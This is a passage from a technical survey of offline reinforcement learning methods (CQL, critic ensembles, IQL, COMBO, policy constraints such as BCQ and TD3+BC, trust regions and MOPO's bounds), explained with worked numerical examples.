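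*Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives 1 to 10 as the usual range for alpha, but the same alpha has less effect where the Q-values are larger and further apart. Kumar and colleagues prove that CQL is equivalent to maximizing the return in the recorded data minus a penalty for departing from the behaviour policy, which explains why it penalizes a rare action even when that action is good.

The method of Kumar and colleagues includes a term that raises the Q-values of recorded actions. Without this term, every Q-value would tend to be too low. Including it may make some Q-values for recorded actions too high, so the caution applies to the average value of the policy's actions rather than to each Q-value.

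On D4RL datasets from a single policy, CQL roughly matched the best earlier methods. It did far better on datasets that mixed data from different policies. On Walker2d with random and expert data combined, CQL scored 91.1 and the best other method scored 2.7.

*Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) tries to reduce the excess pessimism by using several recorded steps in each target instead of one. The resulting Q-values are closer to those of the behaviour policy, which makes the method cautious about departing from it. Kim and Oh report that it consistently beat single-step methods on D4RL.

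### The lowest of many critics

A second approach trains several Q-networks, or critics, and uses the lowest of their estimates. Online algorithms commonly do this with two critics to reduce overestimation. *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (An, Moon and colleagues, 2021) introduced SAC-N, which raises the number from two to N and changes nothing else. Every critic trains towards the same target, which contains the lowest of the N Q-values for the next action. The policy learns to choose actions whose lowest Q-value is high.

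Taking the minimum of the critics' estimates works as an uncertainty penalty. If the estimates are independent draws from a normal distribution, the lowest of two lies on average 0.56 standard deviations below the mean, the lowest of ten 1.54 and the lowest of 500 about 3.0. Adding critics therefore has the same effect as raising lambda, but it is inefficient, since going from ten critics to 500 only doubles the penalty.

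Critics, like the dynamics models in an ensemble, tend to agree on recorded actions and disagree elsewhere. An and colleagues confirmed this on HalfCheetah, where taking the minimum penalized random actions much more than recorded ones. But on Hopper's medium dataset, SAC-N needed 500 critics to learn stably because the critics were too similar. Suppose five critics all give a recorded action a value of 1 and predict that pushing a joint slightly harder would add 1. The minimum for the unseen action is then 2, so there is no penalty. If three of the critics instead predict a loss of 1, the minimum is 0.

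An and colleagues' second method, EDAC, is designed to create this variety. At each recorded action, it computes the direction in which each critic's Q-value rises fastest and adds a loss term that grows as these directions become more alike. The critics still give similar values to the recorded action, but their values for nearby actions now differ. On the Hopper datasets where SAC-N needed 200 to 500 critics, EDAC needed fewer than 50. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes SAC-N as often needing a large ensemble for stable performance.

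An and colleagues compared the methods on 18 D4RL datasets for the moving robots. They measured the computing resources each method used on Hopper's medium dataset, where their own methods need the most critics. The other three methods build on plain soft actor-critic (SAC).

| Method | Average D4RL score | Seconds per 1,000 updates | GPU memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 16.2 | 21.4 | 1.3 |
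| CQL | 73.7 | 38.2 | 1.4 |
| SAC-N | 84.5 | 44.1 | 5.1 |
| EDAC | 85.2 | 30.8 | 1.8 |

CQL is slow despite its few critics, because with continuous actions it must estimate the sum of exponentials from sampled actions at every update. SAC-N's large ensemble increases memory use more than running time, since a graphics processor can run the critics in parallel. SAC-N does worse with very little data. Trained on 5,000 steps of people controlling a robot hand that turns a pen, it scored 9.5, compared with 52.1 for EDAC.

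### Pessimistic bootstrapping

SAC-N and EDAC compute a training target only for recorded actions, so the values of unseen actions change only because the network generalizes. PBRL, from Bai, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning*, also trains the critics on unseen actions. It measures uncertainty U as the standard deviation of the critics' Q-values and applies it in two places:

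- For a recorded transition, each critic's target is r + gamma × [Q(s′, a′) − beta_in × U(s′, a′)].
- The algorithm also takes recorded states, lets the current policy choose an action in each, and gives each critic the target Q(s, a) − beta_ood × U(s, a).

The reward for an unseen action is unknown, so the second target is the critic's own estimate minus a penalty. This target keeps lowering the action's Q-value as long as the policy keeps choosing the action and the critics disagree about it. If they agree, the value hardly changes. Bai and colleagues set negative targets to zero to stabilize early training. They start with a large penalty weight, beta_ood, because the early uncertainty estimates are poor, and reduce it as training goes on.

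The PBRL experiments showed that the first penalty alone did not control the values of unseen actions. Giving every unseen action a target of zero made the agent too pessimistic. Six or more critics gave reasonable results. Across 15 D4RL datasets, PBRL averaged 74.4 and CQL averaged 67.4, although PBRL was behind early in training.

Bai and colleagues criticize CQL for penalizing all unseen actions equally. More precisely, CQL gives unseen actions with the same Q-value the same penalty, no matter how close they are to the data.

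### Implicit Q-learning

Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, avoid the problem by never computing the Q-value of an unseen action during training. Their method, IQL, adds a network V(s) that estimates the value of a state when the agent takes one of the better recorded actions there. The target for a Q-value becomes r + gamma × V(s′), which contains no next action a′.

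V(s) is an expectile of the Q-values of the recorded actions. To find it, the algorithm minimizes the squared difference between Q(s, a) and V(s), weighted by tau when Q(s, a) is above V(s) and by 1 − tau when it is below. When tau is 0.5, the two weights are equal and V(s) is the average of the Q-values. As tau approaches 1, V(s) approaches the highest Q-value among the recorded actions.

In the state where 90% of the records have a value of 1 and 10% have a value of 2, the average is 1.1. A tau of 0.7 gives about 1.21, 0.9 gives 1.5, and 0.99 gives about 1.92. Since these values enter the targets for earlier states, IQL can combine good parts of different recorded sequences. A method that learns only the average value of past behaviour can't do this, and Kostrikov and colleagues found that such methods did very poorly in D4RL's harder mazes.

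The separate network V also prevents IQL from overvaluing an action because of lucky outcomes. Suppose an action pays 0 or 10 with equal probability. With a high tau, an expectile over individual outcomes would be close to 10. IQL first averages the outcomes to get a Q-value of 5, then takes the expectile over actions.

Finally, IQL trains a policy to imitate the recorded actions, weighting each by exp(b × (Q(s, a) − V(s))). With b = 3, the better action in the example gets about 20 times the weight of the worse one, so the policy takes it about 69% of the time instead of 10%. IQL doesn't use the policy to train the Q-values, so the policy's mistakes can't affect them.

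IQL can still overestimate values if tau is too high. A recorded action can look good because of an error in its Q-value, and a tau near 1 gives most weight to such errors. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) found that a high tau cut IQL's total score by 16.2%. The score was not unusually sensitive to tau, since leaving out reward normalization lowered it by 17.2% and changing the policy's learning rate lowered it by 14.4%.

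### COMBO

CQL lowers Q-values only in recorded states. *COMBO* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea to rollouts in a learned dynamics model. The method largely follows MOPO's procedure, but it doesn't penalize the simulated reward and needs no estimate of the model's uncertainty. Instead, it makes the Q-values cautious when it updates them on a mixture of recorded and simulated transitions. Alongside the ordinary loss, it lowers the Q-values of states and actions that the current policy reaches in the model and raises those of states and actions in the dataset.

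Lowering and raising cancel out where rollouts and data coincide. If the rollouts that train the Q-values come from the current policy, minimizing the loss for a single state and action shifts the Q-value away from its target by:

−beta × (share of rollouts − share of data) / share of the training mixture

Suppose beta is 1 and half of the mixture is recorded data. A state-action pair that makes up 2% of the rollouts keeps its value if it also makes up 2% of the data, and loses 0.67 if it makes up 1%. A pair that occurs only in rollouts loses 2, which is the most any pair can lose in one update. CQL has no such limit because it has no simulated transitions to supply a target for unseen actions. The loss can still build up through bootstrapping, but as with MOPO's gradual penalty, a large enough error in the predicted reward will outweigh it.

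In practice, Yu and colleagues also lower Q-values in recorded states, which made training more stable. Their method, COMBO, scored highest on 9 of the 12 D4RL robot locomotion datasets they used.

### What each method treats as unfamiliar

| Method | What counts as unfamiliar | Computing cost | What it can penalize by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | An action with a high Q-value that is rare or absent in the data for that state | Few critics, but many sampled actions per update | Good actions that are rare in the data, and safe ones close to it |
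| SAC-N and EDAC | An action on which the critics disagree | Up to 500 critics for SAC-N, fewer than 50 for EDAC | Good actions on which the critics happen to differ |
| PBRL | The same | Six critics or more, plus a batch of unseen actions | The same, especially early in training |
| IQL | Every unseen action | One extra network and no sampled actions | Nothing directly, but it ignores good unseen actions |
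| COMBO | A state and action more common in rollouts than in the data | A dynamics model, rollouts and CQL's penalty | Rollouts that the model predicts correctly |

An example shows how much the definition matters. A state has a recorded action worth 1 and two unseen actions, each with an average Q-value of 2. One unseen action is close to the recorded action, and the critics' estimates of it have a standard deviation of 0.1. The other is far away, with a standard deviation of 1. CQL pushes both down by 0.42 × alpha. The lowest of ten critics' estimates is about 1.85 for the near action and 0.46 for the far one, so an agent using that minimum takes the near one. IQL uses neither Q-value and imitates the recorded action.

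The ensemble does best if the near action really is worth about 2, but worst if all ten critics make the same error about it, because its only protection is disagreement among the critics. CQL and IQL don't depend on that disagreement, but they give up possible gains.

### Adjusting the caution by state

CQL's alpha and IQL's tau are the same in every state, although the data may cover some states far better than others. Several recent methods vary them. *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) multiplies CQL's penalty by exp(beta × u), where u is the estimated uncertainty of the patient's recent history. Where u is near 0, the method behaves like ordinary CQL with a mild penalty, and where beta × u reaches 2, the penalty is 7.4 times as strong.

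*UNIQ* (2026) lowers IQL's tau in uncertain states. In the example with 90% and 10% of the records, reducing tau from 0.9 to 0.5 would lower the state's value from 1.5 to 1.1, so the agent would have less reason to go to that state. *UNIQ* also subtracts a multiple of the critics' disagreement from the value, and uses data held back from training to scale its uncertainty estimate.

*From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) makes another addition to IQL, a reward penalty that doesn't need an ensemble. Before training, it measures how far each recorded state and action lies from its nearest neighbours in the dataset and penalises unusually large distances. It doubles the base penalty where the data are thinnest and halves it where they are densest. During training, the algorithm only has to look up the penalties in a table.

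*Dynamic Uncertainty Estimation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces DURL, a modification of PBRL. PBRL penalizes whatever actions its policy samples, including some that the data cover well. DURL trains a separate network to estimate how common each sampled action is in the data, exempts the most common ones, and penalizes the rest in proportion to the critics' disagreement. It also learns the penalty's two weights during training, but they are the same for all states, so the penalty varies by state only through the disagreement and the exemption for common actions.

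Wang and colleagues report that DURL averages 84.5 over 15 D4RL datasets, compared with 75.0 for PBRL and 66.7 for CQL, and that it beats PBRL on all 15. They don't compare it with EDAC, whose scores in An and colleagues' earlier paper average about 82.9 on the same datasets. The DURL and EDAC averages come from separate experiments, and a difference of 1.6 points is too small to rank the methods.

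## How can a policy be held close to past behaviour?

A policy constraint restricts which actions the agent takes, whereas uncertainty penalties and cautious Q-values lower its estimate of what an unfamiliar action is worth. A policy that takes only actions similar to the recorded ones rarely relies on a badly wrong Q-value, so bootstrapping passes on fewer errors. The designer has to decide how to measure similarity and how much departure to allow.

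### KL divergence

A common measure is KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. Let β(a) be the probability that the behaviour policy takes action a in some state, and π(a) the probability that the learned policy takes it. Then:

KL(π‖β) = Σₐ π(a) × log(π(a) / β(a))

This is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Suppose the behaviour policy takes one action 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. A policy that takes each action half the time has a KL divergence of 0.51 from it, and a policy that always takes the rarer action has a divergence of 2.30. The divergence is infinite for a policy that sometimes takes an action the behaviour policy never takes.

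KL divergence depends on the order of the two policies. KL(β‖π) is 0.37 for the half-and-half policy, and it can stay finite when the learned policy π takes actions that β never takes. Constraints meant to keep an agent within its data therefore usually put the learned policy first, as in KL(π‖β).

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Suppose the agent maximizes its average Q-value minus a price, alpha, for each nat of divergence:

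Σₐ π(a) × Q(a) − alpha × KL(π‖β)

The best policy multiplies each action's behaviour probability by exp(Q/alpha) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

π*(a) = β(a) × exp(Q(a)/alpha) / Z, where Z = Σₐ β(a) × exp(Q(a)/alpha)

To see why, take the logarithm of this formula and solve for Q(a), which gives Q(a) = alpha × [log π*(a) − log β(a) + log Z]. Substituting this into the objective turns it into alpha × log Z − alpha × KL(π‖π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is zero when π = π* and negative otherwise.

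In the state with behaviour probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, let the common action have a Q-value of 0 and the rare one a Q-value of 1:

| Alpha | Probability of the better action | KL from the behaviour policy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.0005 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| 0.25 | 0.86 | 1.58 |
| 0.1 | 0.9996 | 2.30 |

The weights that IQL gives to recorded actions follow the same formula, with an alpha of 1/b.

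An action with zero probability under the behaviour policy keeps zero probability, however high its Q-value. In practice this protection is weaker, because a neural network fitted to the data usually gives every action some small probability. If alpha is 0.25 and an action has a fitted probability of one in a million, the action becomes as likely as all the others combined when the agent overestimates its Q-value by about 3.5.

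The effect of alpha also depends on the scale of the rewards. In *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation*, Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues (2018) use the same formula with the agent's current policy in place of β. They found alpha hard to choose for this reason, so they set a limit on the KL divergence and calculated alpha from it. In the example, a limit of 0.1 gives the better action a probability of about 0.26 whether the Q-values are 0 and 1 or 0 and 10. A fixed alpha of 1 would give 0.23 in the first case and 0.9996 in the second.

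### Matching the distribution or staying within the support

A KL penalty can hold the agent back even where the data are plentiful, because KL divergence measures the change in probabilities whether or not the data are sparse. Suppose the behaviour policy chooses uniformly at random among ten actions, one with a Q-value of 1 and the others with 0. The data cover all ten equally well, so the agent could safely take the best one every time. But with an alpha of 1, the KL-penalized policy takes it only 23% of the time, the same as when the action was rare and the alternative was common.

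*Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) therefore distinguishes a distribution constraint, which keeps the learned probabilities close to the behaviour policy's, from a support constraint. Under a support constraint, the policy must not take any action whose probability under the behaviour policy is below a threshold, epsilon, but can divide its probability among the remaining actions in any way. With an epsilon of 0.05, the agent in the ten-action example can always take the best action.

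They also prove a bound on how far the resulting policy can fall short of the best possible one. One term grows as the allowed policies reach states that are rarer in the data, because Q-value errors are larger there and bootstrapping spreads them. The other term grows as the constraint excludes better policies. Raising epsilon shrinks the first term and enlarges the second.

Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid. The agent has to travel from the top-left corner to the bottom-left, but the recorded behaviour mostly goes to the bottom-right, with a little random exploration. Without a constraint, large errors spread from the rarely visited squares to the others. An agent that has to copy the behaviour policy avoids most of these errors but heads for the wrong corner. An intermediate constraint works best.

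Under a support constraint, an action just above the threshold may have only a few records in the data, yet the policy can still take it every time if its Q-value is too high.

### From BCQ to TD3+BC

Between 2018 and 2021, researchers proposed several policy constraints and then found that much of the machinery was unnecessary.

Fujimoto and colleagues proposed batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) as their remedy for extrapolation error. It starts by fitting a generative model to the data, a network that produces random actions of the kind recorded in a given state. To choose an action, the agent then does the following:

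1. Sample n actions from the generative model.
2. Let another network shift each of them by at most a small amount, Phi, to raise its Q-value.
3. Take the candidate with the highest Q-value.

BCQ imitates the data when n is 1 and Phi is 0, and approaches ordinary Q-learning as both grow. With ten candidates (n = 10), an action that the behaviour policy takes 10% of the time has about a 65% chance of being among them, while one that it takes 0.1% of the time has about a 1% chance. A small n therefore keeps most rare actions out of the maximization.

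Fujimoto and colleagues tested BCQ on the three kinds of dataset they had used earlier and on 100,000 steps from an expert that took random actions 30% of the time and had noise added to its other actions. BCQ was the only method that matched or beat the behaviour policy every time, using the same settings throughout. It did much better than the noisy expert.

Kumar and colleagues, however, found that BCQ often performed about as well as plain imitation, which is a poor result when the data come from a random or half-trained policy. Their own method, BEAR, aims for a support constraint. It compares a few actions sampled from the policy with a few from the data, using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is small when the two groups lie close together. In their simulations, MMD computed from a few samples depended more on the range of the actions than on how often each occurred. BEAR limits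 the average MMD to 0.05 and increases the penalty's weight whenever the policy exceeds the limit.

BEAR beat BCQ on data from partly trained policies and learned well from both random and near-optimal data. When Kumar and colleagues replaced MMD with KL divergence, returns on the data from partly trained policies fell, even after they tuned the KL version by hand. They took this as support for their argument against distribution constraints.

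Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested which parts of these methods mattered. Their framework, BRAC, can reproduce both BCQ and BEAR, so they could change one part at a time. They used four simulated robots with five datasets each, and tried 30 combinations of learning rate and constraint strength for each variant.

"Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning" found that MMD, two forms of KL divergence and the Wasserstein distance performed about equally well. Measures designed to match supports brought no clear benefit. Four critics were only marginally better than two, and a fixed penalty weight did slightly better than BEAR's adjustable one. BEAR's policy almost never met the MMD limit, so its penalty weight kept rising during training and it acted like a method with a large penalty rather than a constraint.

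These results weaken the case for support constraints on robot tasks, but not necessarily elsewhere. Wu and colleagues suspect that noise in the behaviour policy leads the robots to varied states but adds little variety to the actions taken in any one state. In that case, staying within the support is nearly equivalent to matching the distribution. They expect the difference to matter more in small problems, such as the ten-action example.

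The comparison also shows that tuning can easily mislead. KL divergence looked worse than MMD when Wu and colleagues used the settings that were best for MMD, but the difference disappeared when each method had its own best settings. They found these settings by testing policies in the real environment, which an offline designer can't do.

BRAC can apply the penalty in two places. A "policy regularization" version uses it only when updating the policy. A "value penalty" version also subtracts it from the targets for the Q-values:

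r + gamma × [Q(s′, a′) − alpha × D(s′)]

Here D(s′) is the divergence between the learned policy and the behaviour policy in the next state. Like MOPO's penalty, this penalty passes back to earlier steps. The value penalty usually did slightly better but was slightly more sensitive to its settings.

*BRAC+* (2021) proves that Q-values can diverge even when the policy update includes a penalty for leaving past behaviour. To address this, it adds a term that limits how steeply the Q-values change.

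Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the constraint to a single term. They started with TD3, an online actor-critic algorithm with two critics whose policy gives one definite action per state. Their version, TD3+BC, trains the policy to maximize:

lambda × Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

Here a is the recorded action, and BC stands for behaviour cloning, another name for imitation. Lambda multiplies the Q-value, so a larger lambda makes the agent less cautious, the opposite of its effect in MOPO. The only other change to TD3 is to rescale every state feature to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

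*Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* adds that TD3+BC divides the Q-values by their average absolute value in each batch, so the scale of the rewards makes no difference. Suppose that, near the recorded action, the rescaled Q-value rises by 0.4 for each unit of change in the action. With a lambda of 1, the best action is 0.2 units from the recorded one. If the slope doubles, the policy moves twice as far.

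The squared distance is closely related to KL divergence. If two policies draw their actions from normal distributions with the same standard deviation, the KL divergence between them is half the squared distance between their means, with distance measured in standard deviations. Fujimoto and Gu see no fundamental reason to prefer one measure of distance over another. TD3+BC matched the best methods of its time on D4RL and took less than half as long to run. *Expert or not?* (2025) still describes it as doing well on a variety of tasks.

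Fujimoto and Gu also found a problem with every offline algorithm they tested. At the end of training, a policy with a good average return could do very badly in some episodes, and its return could change sharply between evaluations. TD3 trained online did not have this problem. Since TD3+BC's policy is deterministic, randomness in its actions can't be the cause. Fujimoto and Gu suspect that the policy reaches states outside the dataset and generalizes poorly there. The imitation term compares actions only in recorded states, so small departures can still compound over an episode.

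### Data with more than one good action

The squared-error term works badly when people have solved the same problem in different ways. Suppose half the recorded drivers steer left around an obstacle, an action of −1, and half steer right, an action of +1. The average squared distance to the recorded actions is 2 if the policy steers left or right, but only 1 if it drives straight ahead, an action of 0. The squared-error term therefore pulls the policy towards driving into the obstacle, which no driver did. A single normal distribution fitted to the data has the same problem, since its mean is 0.

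Diffusion and flow policies can represent data in which the agent sometimes steers left and sometimes steers right in the same situation. A diffusion policy starts with random noise and removes it in several small steps until an action remains. A flow policy moves the noise towards an action along a path learned from the data. In both cases, some noise values lead to steering left and others to steering right.

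Diffusion Q-learning (Wang, Hunt and Zhou, 2022) trains a diffusion policy both to imitate the recorded actions and to choose actions with high Q-values. This requires backpropagating through every denoising step, which is slow and can be unstable. Flow Q-learning (Park, Li and Levine, 2025) avoids this by training two policies. The first, a flow policy, only imitates the data. The second turns noise into an action in a single step. It learns to increase the Q-value of that action while staying close to the action that the flow policy produces from the same noise. If the data contains both left and right turns around an obstacle, noise that the flow policy turns into a left turn therefore pulls the second policy only towards turning left, not towards the obstacle in the middle.

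VPFlow, the 2026 planner that searches for the best noise, builds the constraint into the generator, much as BCQ did with an older kind of generative model. If the generator sometimes produces actions that are not in the training data, the search for the highest score may find them.

### When the model of past behaviour is overconfident

Calculating a KL penalty usually requires a model of the behaviour policy, because the dataset contains its actions but not their probabilities. A common choice is a neural network that predicts a mean and a standard deviation for the action in each state. If π and β are both normal distributions, the divergence is:

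KL(π‖β) = log(σ_β/σ_π) + (σ_π² + (μ_π − μ_β)²) / (2σ_β²) − ½

If the two means differ by 0.5 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the divergence is 0.5. If the fitted standard deviation of the behaviour policy then falls to 0.01 and nothing else changes, the divergence rises to about 2,500.

In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) fitted networks to expert demonstrations and found that the predicted variance was small near the data and collapsed towards zero further away. The network should be least certain there, but it is trained only to fit the recorded states. A KL penalty towards this network then forces the agent to copy its actions in the states where they are least reliable.

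To isolate the effect, Rudner and colleagues took a behaviour policy whose mean actions achieved 60% of the best possible performance and set its variance to fixed values between 0.01 and 0.001. As the variance shrank, the penalty and its gradients grew very large, and the agent learned slowly or not at all. Even smaller variances caused numerical overflow.

They then tried several estimates of the variance on a task in which a robot hand opens a door, keeping the mean actions the same. Estimates from neural networks, including ensembles, gave success rates of at most 20%, and setting a minimum variance of about 0.01 didn't solve the problem. A Gaussian process, a statistical method whose variance grows with distance from the data, gave nearly 100%. The Gaussian process takes more computation. With 15,000 recorded steps on HalfCheetah, each round of training took about 47 seconds instead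 of 12, although with 1,000 steps it took only 16.

The agents in these experiments practised online, so they visited many states that the experts had not. The problem should be less severe for an offline agent that computes the penalty only in recorded states, and more severe if it also uses simulated rollouts. TD3+BC has no variance to collapse, because it compares the policy's action directly with the recorded one.

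### Trust regions

A trust region also limits how much the policy can change, but measures the change from the policy before the update instead of from the behaviour policy. Its original purpose was to stop an online agent from getting worse after an update.

The idea goes back to conservative policy iteration, which Kakade and Langford proposed in 2002. If an agent estimated the Q-values of its current policy and switched at once to the action with the highest Q-value in every state, it would visit different states, where the estimates may not hold. Kakade and Langford's agent instead follows the new policy with a small probability, zeta, and the old one otherwise. If zeta is small enough, the return is guaranteed to rise.

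The zeta needed to guarantee improvement can be very small. *Cautious Policy Programming* (Zhu, Kitamura and Matsubara, 2021) gives a formula for the zeta that maximizes the guaranteed improvement. It uses the advantage of an action, which is its Q-value minus the average Q-value of the old policy's actions in that state. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99, the new policy has an average advantage of 0.1 in the states that the old one visits, its advantage varies by up to 1 between states, and in some state the two policies never choose the same action. The formula then gives a zeta of about 0.000005. The formula also requires the largest differences in advantage and between the two policies over all states, which are impractical to compute in a large problem.

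Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the guarantee from mixtures to any policy that chooses its actions at random:

J(new) ≥ L(new) − C × maxₛ KL(old‖new)

J is the policy's real return. L is an estimate of it that assumes the new policy will visit the same states as the old one. The last term allows for the error this causes, using the largest KL divergence between the two policies in any state. The two sides are equal when the new policy matches the old one, so any policy that raises the right-hand side above that value must have a higher real return than the old one. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026), which applies the bound to training language models, notes that it also holds with the KL divergence reversed.

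*Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) gives the constant as C = 4 × gamma × max|A| / (1 − gamma)², where A is the advantage. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a largest advantage of 1, C is 39,600, so an update with a KL divergence of 0.01 subtracts 396 from the bound. An agent that earned a reward of 1 at every step forever would have a return of only 100, so following the bound exactly would allow only tiny steps.

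TRPO therefore drops the penalty and maximizes L while keeping the KL divergence, averaged over the states that the old policy visits, below a fixed limit. The policies within this limit form the trust region. This gives up the strict guarantee of improvement, but *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) reports that such steps usually improve the policy, and proves a limit on how much return a single step can lose.

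A trust region limits how far each update moves the policy, but not how far the policy ends up from where it started. Suppose a policy chooses its action from a normal distribution with a fixed standard deviation, and each update has a KL divergence of 0.01 from the policy before it. The divergence is half the squared distance between the means, measured in standard deviations, so each update can move the mean by √0.02, or about 0.14 standard deviations. A hundred updates in the same direction move it by about 14 standard deviations. The final policy then has a KL divergence of 100 from the first, although the hundred individual divergences add up to 1. If each update moved the mean in a random direction, the expected divergence from the first policy would also be 1. But an optimizer that follows the same error in the Q-values will tend to keep moving in the same direction.

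The same drift occurs with the exponential formula. In the state with behaviour probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, an agent with an alpha of 1 that always measures its distance from the behaviour policy takes the better action 23% of the time, however long it trains. If it measures its distance from its previous policy instead, it takes that action 23% of the time after one update, 45% after two, 94% after five and 99.96% after ten.

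Online, this drift is often harmless, because each new policy collects new data. Offline, a trust region can slow the agent's drift away from the dataset but can't prevent it. Fujimoto and colleagues describe BCQ as adapting the trust-region idea to offline learning, because it keeps the policy close to the mixture of policies that collected the data. Developers of language models can face the same choice between measuring a policy's distance from the previous policy and measuring it from a fixed base model.

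## What do these methods guarantee?

When a designer can't test a policy before using it, theorems that come with several offline methods can give some assurance that it won't do badly. Such a theorem usually gives a lower bound on the policy's real return, or limits how far that return can fall below another policy's. MOPO's theorem does both, and its proof shows where the uncertainty penalty comes from.

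### A floor under the real return

Yu and colleagues start from the gap between the reward a policy earns in the learned model and in reality. They assume the reward function is known, so the model can be wrong only about the next state.

Imagine running a policy in the model for the first j steps and in the real environment after that. If j is 0, the whole run is real. As j grows, more of it is simulated. Going from j to j + 1 changes only whether the model or the real environment supplies one particular next state. Adding up the effects of all these changes gives the whole gap, because the returns in between cancel out. This result is the telescoping lemma:

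model return − real return = gamma × discounted sum of G(s, a) over the policy's steps in the model

G(s, a) is the average value of the next states the model predicts, minus the average value of the next states that actually follow. A state's value here is the return the policy would get in the real environment, starting from that state.

Suppose a walking robot's next step has a 5% chance of ending in a fall, but the model predicts 2%. If standing is worth 50 and lying on the ground is worth 0, G is 0.98 × 50 − 0.95 × 50 = 1.5. If the robot takes this step once, ten steps into the task, the model overstates the return by 0.99^11 × 1.5, or about 1.34.

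G depends on real values, so nobody can calculate it offline, but it has an upper limit. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, every value lies between 0 and 1/(1 − gamma), which is 100 for a gamma of 0.99. A wrong prediction can then change the average value by at most 100 times the total variation distance between the predicted and real distributions, which is the share of probability that the model puts in the wrong place. In the robot example this distance is 0.03, so the limit on G is 3, twice the true figure.

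Now suppose that u(s, a) is an estimate of the model's error that is never below the total variation distance. Replacing G with its limit gives:

real return ≥ discounted sum of [r(s, a) − lambda × u(s, a)] over the policy's steps in the model, where lambda = gamma/(1 − gamma)

The right-hand side is MOPO's penalized return. An agent that maximizes it raises a lower bound on its real return, and the theory gives the value of lambda, so lambda needs no tuning. If rewards can range from −1 to 1, values span twice the range and lambda has to be twice as large. Yu and colleagues' formula omits this factor of two.

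Total variation distance ignores how far apart two states are. If a robot's joint ends up at exactly 60.0 degrees and the model predicts exactly 60.1, the distance is 1, the largest possible, because the true and predicted distributions have no outcome in common. It would also be 1 if the model had wrongly predicted a fall. This version of the floor is therefore almost useless in environments without randomness. Yu and colleagues give a second version, which assumes that a state's value changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance between states. An error of 0.1 degrees then lowers the floor very little. But they point out that a designer generally can't verify this assumption, and it is doubtful wherever a small difference in position decides whether the robot falls.

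### The most a policy can lose

The floor leads to a comparison with any rival policy, whether it is the behaviour policy or the best policy possible. Let E be the discounted sum of u over the steps that the rival would take in the model. Yu and colleagues compare the two policies as follows:

1. The learned policy's real return is at least its penalized return, by the floor.
2. Its penalized return is at least the rival's, because the learned policy maximizes this quantity.
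3. The rival's penalized return is its return in the model minus lambda × E.
4. The rival's return in the model is at least its real return minus lambda × E, because the model's errors can also make a policy look worse than it is.

The learned policy therefore loses at most 2 × lambda × E against any rival. Half of this bound comes from the penalty and half from the model's possible underestimate of the rival. The bound depends only on the model's errors along the rival's path. If the model is accurate along the path of the behaviour policy, which produced the training data, the learned policy should do about as well as that policy or better.

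The size of the bound depends heavily on the discount factor. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a gamma of 0.99, the return can't exceed 100, and lambda is 0.99/0.01 = 99. An average error of 0.01 per step gives an E of 0.01/0.01 = 1, so the bound on the loss is 2 × 99 × 1 = 198. A policy can't lose more than 100, so the bound guarantees nothing. To limit the loss to 10, the error per step would have to be at most about 0.0005, so the model could put only about one part in 2,000 of the probability in the wrong place.

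| Gamma | Largest possible return | Lambda | Bound on the loss if the error is 0.01 per step | Error per step that limits the loss to 10% of the largest return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 1.8 | 0.0056 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 198 | 0.0005 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 999 | 19,980 | 0.00005 |

The horizon enters the guarantee twice, through lambda and through E. The trust-region bound has a similar constant, so researchers don't follow it exactly either.

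The bound is loose, but a small model error can make the predicted return far too high. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step until it falls and nothing afterwards, with a discount factor of 0.99. It falls 1% of the time at each step, but the model predicts that it never falls. The model's error is 0.01 per step, its predicted return is 100, and the real return is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50. The lower bound for this policy is 100 − 99 = 1, which is valid but far below the real return.

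### The assumption about the error estimate

The guarantees above depend on u never being too low. In the last example, the recorded data might contain no falls. Every model in an ensemble would then predict that the robot keeps walking, so their disagreement would be zero and the floor would be calculated as 100 when the real return is 50.

The floor is guaranteed only if u is high enough wherever the learned policy goes in the model, and the designer doesn't know in advance where that will be. Being right on average isn't enough, because optimization tends to lead the policy to the errors that u misses, and a single one can make the floor too high. If the model predicts that the first action leads to a state worth 100, but it really leads to one worth 0, and u is 0, the floor is 99 too high.

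Yu and colleagues write that the u they use in practice "lacks theoretical guarantees". It is a predicted variance, which has no fixed relation to total variation distance. The theoretical lambda may therefore also be a poor choice, and they suggest a larger one where u underestimates the true error.

MOPO also differs from the theorem in that it trains a neural network on short rollouts that start from recorded states, whereas the theorem is about the policy with the highest penalized return over whole simulated runs. So the theorem explains why a penalty makes sense, but it doesn't cover the policies in the D4RL experiments.

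### Data that cover one good policy

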